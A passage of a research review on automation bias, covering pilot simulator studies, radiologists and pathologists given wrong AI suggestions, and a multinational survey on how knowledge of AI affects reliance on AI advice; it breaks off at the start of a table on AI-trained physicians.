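*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

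In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recounts that some pilots in this experiment and a 2001 follow-up justified the shutdown by saying they remembered several indicators confirming the fire, but none had been present. Mosier calls this a "phantom memory" and argues that experience can work against pilots by leading them to see what they expect. A novice who doesn't know what normally accompanies an engine fire could hardly invent the right details. However, the pilots described these memories after they had acted, so they may have been constructing a justification, and the false memories may have played no part in the decision.

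The more experienced pilots in the 1998 experiment were also more prone to omission errors. This seems to count against the skill explanation, but experience is only a proxy for skill. Pilots who fly for years with reliable automation become more skilled, and they also learn that checking it rarely reveals a problem. More experienced pilots may also differ from their colleagues in age or in the aircraft they trained on.

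The engine fire is also a poor test of deference because ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. In one of Skitka's later studies, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. She scored their choices from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so the students tended to favour whichever source called for a shutdown. Some of the pilots might likewise have shut down the engine on a lone warning from any source, including a colleague.

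### Training, crews and accountability

Skitka then tested several ways of reducing the errors on 144 students, who did the same flight task alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student worked the controls while the other helped watch the displays and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told some participants that they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

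Only the lesson about these errors made a difference. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 (55%) among those who had to check and 3.84 (64%) among those who could check but didn't have to. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 across the experiment. The second crew member and the on-screen reminder reduced neither kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same findings on crews and training in a 2000 journal article.

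The lesson taught participants nothing new about reading a gauge, so those who benefited must already have been able to spot the wrong instructions. They learned how people go wrong with automated aids, which may itself be a skill that users lack. The lesson failed to reduce omission errors, perhaps because no message appears to prompt a check. A person can learn to look at the gauge whenever a message appears, but to catch an event that the computer has missed, they must keep watching all the gauges.

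The crew result applies to students who were new to the task, with one crew member busy doing arithmetic. Airline crews train together and have set procedures for checking each other's work. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots working in pairs. But as Skitka acknowledges, the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot prevented some of the errors.

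*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that students made fewer errors when experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable in the 1998 experiment, they found no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling.

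Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The 1996 paper by Mosier and colleagues reports the same pattern among students. This correlation is weaker evidence than a successful experiment would be, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. Like the effect of bonuses in the maze experiments, this suggests that some errors came from a lack of effort.

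### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research together with older work on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They argue that attention is central to both problems. Someone with several things to do will give less attention to a task that a machine seems to be handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit. When the machine does fail, the person may miss the problem or follow a wrong instruction. This can happen even when the person checks the right gauge, because people can look at a reading without taking it in.

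They conclude that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts. In their view, simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Skitka's scenario studies support the emphasis on attention. Besides the reactor scenario, she had 70 students imagine an aircraft with a damaged engine and 69 imagine a car with possible engine trouble. In each scenario, she told the students what the computer and the gauges indicated and how reliable each was, so they did not need to look for the conflicting evidence. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average choice was 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable. Skitka inferred that people in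 the flight task had failed to consult the gauges, since the students did not discount gauge readings they were given.

That inference is plausible but indirect. Students who read about an emergency at leisure have more time to compare sources than people who are also steering. Individuals also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario, choices clustered around two values, one on the computer's side and one on the gauges' side, so some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others away from it.

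Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which professional pilots diagnosed problems in an automated cockpit. When the indicators conflicted, the pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses. Their response to contradictory evidence counts against a fixed habit of deferring to automation, but their skill helped less when they had little time to search.

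The conclusion about training holds only if it means that training does not eliminate the bias. Skitka's lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instructions, but participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Attributing the problem to attention also does not settle the dispute about skill. A pilot who fails to look at a gauge may know how to read it, but knowing when to look is arguably part of the skill of working with automation.

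### Why similar errors do not show equal deference

The students were novices at flying, but after brief training and practice they caught almost every critical event when they had no computer. The pilots, too, knew how to diagnose an engine fire. Both groups were competent at their own task and still made errors with the faulty aids, which is good evidence that competence is not enough to prevent automation bias. It does not show whether more competent people are less prone to it, because nobody compared people of high and low skill on the same task.

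Pilots and students could have the same error rate and still defer to automation to different degrees. Suppose pilots with an automated system miss 41% of the faults it fails to announce, as the students did. Faults in a realistic cockpit may be harder to notice than a gauge in a red zone, so suppose pilots without the system would miss 30% anyway. Their accuracy then falls from 70% to 59% with the system, so they miss about 16% of the faults they would have caught alone. The students' accuracy fell from 97% to 59%, so they missed about 39% of the events they would have caught alone, more than twice the pilots' share.

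An unaided baseline matters less for the false fire alarm, since few pilots would shut down a healthy engine without a prompt. But the same rate of compliance can reflect very different judgements about the stakes, because a pilot who ignores a fire warning may lose the aircraft, while a student who presses the wrong button loses nothing.

Aviation Today reports a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklists sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. This suggests that automation can strongly influence trained crews. But the study had no novices, so it cannot show whether training had made the crews less susceptible. A proper test would put trainees and experienced pilots through the same events, with some of each group working without the aid.

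### From warnings to written advice

The cockpit experiments are most relevant to language models when the user could check an answer against a reliable source but is busy with something else. In both settings, people may stop checking because the system is usually right. Mosier also argues that designers of cockpit displays often present complex data in simple pictures, which encourages pilots to respond intuitively when they need to analyse the data. A chatbot's fluent answer may similarly make a difficult question look settled.

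Advice from a chatbot is usually harder to check than a cockpit instruction, however. The students had gauges they knew were always right, and a glance was enough to expose a wrong instruction. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis or a legal argument rarely has anything comparable and may have to find sources, judge their reliability and follow the reasoning. An expert can do this faster and may notice a bad argument from the text alone, whereas an alert that reads "engine fire" contains no argument to assess. Domain skill could therefore protect people more against wrong written advice than it did against wrong cockpit instructions.

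A user can also ask a chatbot for its evidence or point out a contradiction, which the students could not do with their monitor. The chatbot may then correct itself, or it may defend its mistake persuasively. Omissions are harder to probe this way, because the user must suspect that something is missing before asking about it. A student could have found an unannounced event by scanning four gauges, but someone reading a chatbot's summary of a contract will notice a missing clause only if they read the contract or already know what it should contain.

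## Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions

Experiments in medical imaging, unlike the cockpit studies, have given novices and experts the same images with the same wrong advice. Less experienced readers usually followed the advice more often, as the skill explanation predicts. Some of the most experienced readers hardly responded to the AI's mistakes, while others lost nearly half of their accuracy.

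### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

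| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 129.6 months |
| Accuracy with correct suggestions | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong suggestions | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 25% | 31% | 55% |

The figures by experience level come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last row divides each group's accuracy with wrong suggestions by its accuracy with correct ones. By this measure, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they were still far less accurate than when the suggestions were correct. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society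 that published the study, Dratsch says he was surprised that the system's errors affected even highly experienced radiologists.

The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. That may partly reflect caution, since rating a harmless image as suspicious is a less serious mistake than missing a cancer.

They also had reason to think the system was more accurate than they were. On a ten-point scale, their median rating was 9 for the system's accuracy and 2 for their own skill, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The system was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Anyone who would have scored below 70% without it could have improved by accepting every suggestion. Following the system may therefore have been reasonable for a novice, even though it led to many errors on the 12 mammograms where the suggestion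 was deliberately wrong.

### The missing unaided baseline

Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI, a serious limitation that they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The shares in the table therefore use accuracy with correct suggestions as their baseline. Those suggestions probably helped the novices most, because all three groups scored about 80% with them but were almost certainly not equally skilled.

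Suppose that, working alone, the very experienced radiologists would have got 80% of the 12 mammograms right and the inexperienced ones 35%. Both groups would then have lost about 43% of their right answers because of the wrong suggestions, and experience would have given no protection. If the inexperienced radiologists would instead have got 60% right alone, they would have lost 67% of their right answers, and experience would have given considerable protection. We cannot tell from the experiment which scenario is closer to the truth.

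Each radiologist also saw wrong suggestions on some mammograms and correct ones on others, so differences in difficulty between the two sets could explain part of the fall. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because those 12 mammograms would have to be exceptionally hard for very experienced radiologists to score only 45.5% on them unaided. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong advice misleads experts than of how much their expertise protects them.

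The expert group was also small, with only five members. Based on the spread of their scores, a 95% interval for their accuracy with wrong suggestions is roughly 34% to 57%, compared with about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. Chance differences between individuals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its size is uncertain, and another set of 12 mammograms might have produced a different gap.

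### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. The researchers selected scans on which the product had made real mistakes, so that half of them contained at least one false alarm. When the radiologists had the AI, they looked at its marks before examining the original images.

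| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falsely flagged spots rated "certainly no aneurysm": without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same spots: with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Real aneurysms found: without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Real aneurysms found: with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally likely to rule out an aneurysm at the spots that the product wrongly flagged. With AI, the inexperienced readers ruled one out much less often, while the very experienced readers did so as often as without it. Different starting points cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice than the mammogram study is.

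But the same rating meant less when it came from a novice. Working alone, the inexperienced readers missed 31% of the real aneurysms, so they had good reason to doubt themselves when the software flagged something they hadn't seen. With its help, they found every aneurysm. But they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they worked alone. Their behaviour therefore fits both a lack of skill and reasonable reliance on a system that detected more than they did.

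The very experienced readers' results count against the idea that everyone defers to automated advice, but there were only three of these readers. They were also reading scans for a study, with instructions to look for aneurysms, and might be less careful during a busy shift. Two radiologists said that in practice they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. In that situation, a doctor can judge the image correctly and still act on the wrong advice.

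### Cancers the AI did not flag

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, although many readers in their study assumed that it rarely would. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of breast screening that did examine such omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

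These radiologists were thus about 45% less able to detect the cancers than when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time in these cases. They had the skill to find many of these cancers but did not look carefully enough to use it. This supports the attention account from the cockpit research, although the study was small and deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

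Skill may therefore protect people better from false alarms than from omissions. A false alarm directs a specialist to a particular place, and they can use their knowledge to reject it. When the software flags nothing, the specialist has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the aneurysm and breast-screening studies used different readers and images, and the eye-tracking study had no novices.

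### Students and trainees

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. In 2021, participants judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an injury or other abnormality. They answered first without AI, then after seeing a heat map of where the AI had focused, and finally after seeing its yes-or-no diagnosis. The AI was a real system, but it diagnosed only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly.

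When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students lost about 16% of their initial accuracy and the radiographers about 6%. When the AI was right, both groups gained a similar amount, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. If these differences are real, the radiographers' smaller loss was not simply due to stubbornness, because they benefited as much as the students from good advice.

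The evidence is weak, however. Each participant saw only three examinations, and on cases where the AI was wrong, students gave just 53 final answers and radiographers gave 39. More seriously, the radiographers were not very accurate on this test. Across all examinations, they were right 57.4% of the time without AI, compared with 49.9% for the students, and random guessing would be right half the time. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may have kept the radiographers from using much of their expertise.

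Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues found a much wider gap in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. A language model wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. With each case, the residents saw what they were told was an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Half saw an estimate that fitted the case, and the other half saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

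Residents early in their training recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a fitting estimate but only 45.3% with a misleading one. Advanced residents, who had completed a period of training in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Each case appeared with both kinds of estimate, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain why the early residents scored lower with misleading ones.

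This experiment also had no condition without AI. On malignant cases, early residents chose the right BI-RADS category only 44% of the time even when the risk estimate fit the case. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that the residents' trouble with these cases may partly reflect "an inherent skill gap independent of AI influence". The residents would therefore probably have made some of their errors with misleading estimates anyway. The missing baseline matters less for the advanced residents, who lost almost no accuracy.

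That result is close to what the skill explanation predicts for highly skilled people, but the task made errors easy to catch. The text described what the images would have shown, so a resident who knew the rules could work out the answer and see that the risk estimate was far off. A radiologist who is unsure whether a faint shadow is there has no such description to check the AI's suggestion against.

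When residents categorised a case correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still recommended a next step in line with that estimate 19.4% of the time. They may not have known which step the finding called for, or they may have deferred to the AI when choosing one.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Cîrlig and colleagues in which ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. With AI, the residents changed their final category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, they usually said they had trusted the AI rather than looked at a finding again, and counting only changed answers would miss this kind of reliance.

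### Pathologists and the 7% figure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026) reports the pathology experiment mentioned earlier as an example of strong automation bias. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires.

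Their automation bias rate of about 7% is a share of all 560 estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so it is not directly comparable with the seemingly much larger effect on the mammogram readers. If the AI had contradicted 100 correct estimates, for example, the 38 harmful switches would mean that the experts gave up 38% of them. The 7% rate measures how often harmful switches occurred in this experiment, but not how strongly the experts resisted wrong advice.

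The two-week gap adds some uncertainty in the other direction, because an expert who estimates 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later without any advice and cross the threshold by chance. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so we cannot tell how many of the 38 changes were ordinary inconsistency.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured by a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, averaged 0.51. It was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen, a total difference of 0.18. However, only two participants were in the lowest band, and the measure does not separate good advice from bad.

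Time pressure also increased reliance, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were no more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. The countdown left the experts less time to use their knowledge of tumour cells but did not reduce that knowledge. Despite these errors, their estimates were more accurate overall with AI than without it.

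### Medical experts who underuse AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) found that radiologists tend to give AI too little weight. The experiment included 227 professional radiologists, far more than any of the studies above. They estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

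To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who combines all the evidence correctly. In simplified form, their model is:

log odds after advice = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds before advice

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. The ideal decision-maker sets both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 9. The odds should become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half the proper weight multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 43%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", and it is part of the model that best fits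 their data.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow makes a radiologist 75% sure of a condition, and the AI predicts the condition from that shadow alone. The prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should remain 75% sure. Treating it as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise that to 90%.

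In theory, giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, while counting the same evidence twice can make diagnoses worse than they would be without AI. Consistent with this, AI predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. So the same experts can underuse AI overall and still let it worsen some judgements that would have been good without it.

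Agarwal and colleagues therefore contradict Dratsch and colleagues less directly than it first appears. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average weight that radiologists gave to a real AI's predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy when a simulated AI was wrong. The tasks also differed in ways that could affect reliance. Radiologists in the Agarwal study saw the AI's probabilities, information about its past performance and 50 example cases, while those in the Dratsch study saw a suggested category after ten correct suggestions in a row.

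Doctors also gained little from a language model in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. If physicians generally tended to defer to AI, those who asked GPT-4 for a diagnosis should have scored closer to it.

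Five radiology societies acknowledged the dangers of both automation bias and rejecting algorithmic advice in a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

### Years of experience as a proxy for skill

Most of these studies grouped people by training or years of experience, not by how accurately they worked alone, and the group labels can mislead. The "moderately experienced" radiologists in the mammogram study had an average of only 13 months' experience with mammograms, so 22 of the 27 participants came from groups that were fairly new to the task. The similar results in those groups are weak evidence about the effects of a decade of practice.

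Accuracy does not always rise steadily with experience. In the aneurysm study, the moderately experienced readers working without AI found far more aneurysms than the inexperienced readers, but they also raised more false alarms. Their specificity, roughly the share of aneurysm-free scans they correctly cleared, was 70%, compared with 81% for the inexperienced readers and 88% for the very experienced ones. Whether they were more skilled than the inexperienced readers depends on whether missed aneurysms or false alarms matter more.

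Even experienced people can become less skilled if their work comes to depend on AI. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes between the two periods may explain the drop, but no one could have detected it from an endoscopist's years in the job.

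Experience also brings confidence, which could reduce reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. A confident expert may reject wrong advice because they see the error or because they reject most advice. To tell which, researchers need to know how the same person responds when the AI is right.

In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, advanced residents were better than early residents at telling good AI advice from bad. Their median confidence in the AI's estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were appropriate and 1 when they were misleading, compared with 4 and 3 for early residents. The advanced residents were not merely more dismissive of the AI, since they also had more confidence in its appropriate estimates.

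A better test of the skill explanation would measure each reader's unaided accuracy on one set of images and their response to wrong advice on another set of similar difficulty. It could then compare accurate and inaccurate readers with the same years of experience. It would also need many more experts than the five in the mammogram study or the three in the aneurysm study.

### Planted errors and deployed systems

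Sánchez also criticises the mammogram study because its system was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, far more often than systems in clinical use, and because the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. If the very experienced radiologists responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, their overall accuracy would be 71% with a system that is wrong on 30% of images and 81% with one that is wrong on 3%.

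Radiologists who see many AI mistakes may become suspicious and check more, while those who almost never see one may stop checking. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice while understating how readily radiologists would follow a rare mistake by a system they trust.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows that AI can help despite this risk. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, though they might have been if radiologists had missed many that the AI failed to flag. But the trial compared whole screening procedures, so it does not show how often radiologists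 followed wrong advice.

An experiment can include too few false alarms to reflect everyday practice. Kim and colleagues consider software that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of scans without one. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, about 16% of all scans will produce a false alarm, and only about one flagged scan in ten will show a real aneurysm. In their experiment, half of the scans contained a real aneurysm that the software had flagged and no false alarm. Radiologists who use such software every day would see mostly false alarms, so they might learn to dismiss alarms more readily than the inexperienced readers did, at the risk of dismissing a real aneurysm too.

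## Knowledge of AI and reliance across nine countries

The medical studies compared people with different amounts of domain skill, but a doctor who reads scans well may know little about how AI systems fail. If overreliance comes from a lack of AI knowledge, people who know more about AI should follow wrong advice less often, even on an unfamiliar task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested a more complicated hypothesis on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, that people with a little knowledge of AI would rely on it more than people with none or a lot.

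### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features that identified the aircraft.

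After giving a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants saw no recommendation and their first answer stood.

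Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI. The 23% figure is lower than the deference rate because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, experts and novices alike would disagree with the advice in about half of the rounds. If people hardly ever switched when the advice agreed with them, the deference rate was about 46%. The equal rate of disagreement removes one of the distortions described earlier, but Horowitz and Kahn's main measure still counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

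### The curve and the people at its far end

Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined three scores. Familiarity, which covered whether people had heard or read about AI, made up two fifths of the index. Experience, which covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI, made up another two fifths. The last fifth was knowledge, measured by two quiz questions so difficult that only 25 people got full marks on both. The index therefore measures exposure to AI more than understanding of how it fails.

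The table gives the estimated chance that a person switched after AI advice.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate what they know. In their account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with a little knowledge trust it too readily, and well-informed people know when to question it.

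The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. The fitted curve for the combined index, leaving out the control variables, is:

log odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

The linear and squared terms are both statistically significant, the squared term at about the 0.02 level. The curve peaks at an index of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or 0.42. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the fitted switching rate rises with AI background. The averages without control variables peak earlier, at about 0.2, so the turning point depends on the analysis. The coefficients give the 16% figure only at an index of about 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the fitted rate is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

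The effect is also small. The least informed people differ from those at the peak by five percentage points, and the whole model, even with controls for country, age, education and other factors, does little to predict who switched (its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is 0.007). The model also covers only about two thirds of the rounds with AI advice, apparently because the rest came from people who had not answered all the questions about politics or attitudes to AI. People could answer "don't know" to the questions about AI, so those left out may well include many who knew little about it.

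Low switching among people with little AI background does not demonstrate algorithm aversion either, because Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curve only to rounds with AI advice. These people may have been just as reluctant to change their minds for a human analyst.

An analysis in their appendix is more informative about overreliance, because it separates switches that corrected a mistake from those that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Random switching would give about 50%. AI knowledge may therefore help people choose which advice to follow, even if it hardly changes how much they follow. However, few people had a strong AI background, and those who did may also have been better at recognising aircraft under time pressure.

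*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people solved law-school entrance questions with ChatGPT. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. This fits the idea that some knowledge of AI makes people overconfident, but not the idea that further knowledge corrects this.

### What five practice rounds measure

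People who did better in practice switched answers less often. After AI advice, those with no correct practice answers switched in more than 25% of rounds, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. People with perfect scores also paid more attention to the description of the AI, switching in about 20% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not. In the regression, each additional correct practice answer was associated with about one percentage point less switching after AI advice.

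The practice score is a poor measure of skill, so this result is only weak support for the skill explanation. Scores averaged 2.65 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.21, while guessing alone would give an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. If the five rounds were equally hard, lasting differences in skill account for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, and luck accounts for the rest. If 9,000 people guessed every time, about 280 would get a perfect score.

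So much luck in the score would normally make the link between skill and switching look weaker than it is. But participants also saw their results, and a lucky guesser who has just been right five times has reason to feel confident and keep their answers. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence. The link could therefore come entirely from confidence. An experiment could separate confidence from skill by giving randomly chosen participants practice rounds so easy that almost anyone would score well.

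The rates by practice score also don't show whether the switches that people avoided would have been harmful.

### Cadets who knew more about AI

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had a stronger AI background, with an average index of 0.41 against 0.25, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52%.

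The researchers looked for overreliance only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the young public did so in 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the young public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI.

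These rates understate the difference, because the cadets probably started with more right answers. If first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers (8.3 ÷ 77) and the public about 35% (18.2 ÷ 52). This estimate is rough because the real rounds had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft.

Yet neither AI background nor the practice score predicted who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for each person's group. The cadets' advantage may therefore have come from something else, such as military training, selection for the academy or greater interest in the task. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The result doesn't rule out an effect of AI knowledge, because the model had no squared term to capture reliance that rises and then falls as knowledge grows, and the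 practice test was as short as before.

Some of the difference may also be reluctance to switch. Cadets changed their answers in 14% of all rounds with advice, against 23% for the young public. But cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets had learned to match their confidence to a system's record. That is plausible, although the experiment did not vary anyone's training.

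### Trained physicians with faulty diagnoses

People who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so surveys like these can't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Qazi and colleagues instead studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of them, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

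| | Error-free advice | Planted errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
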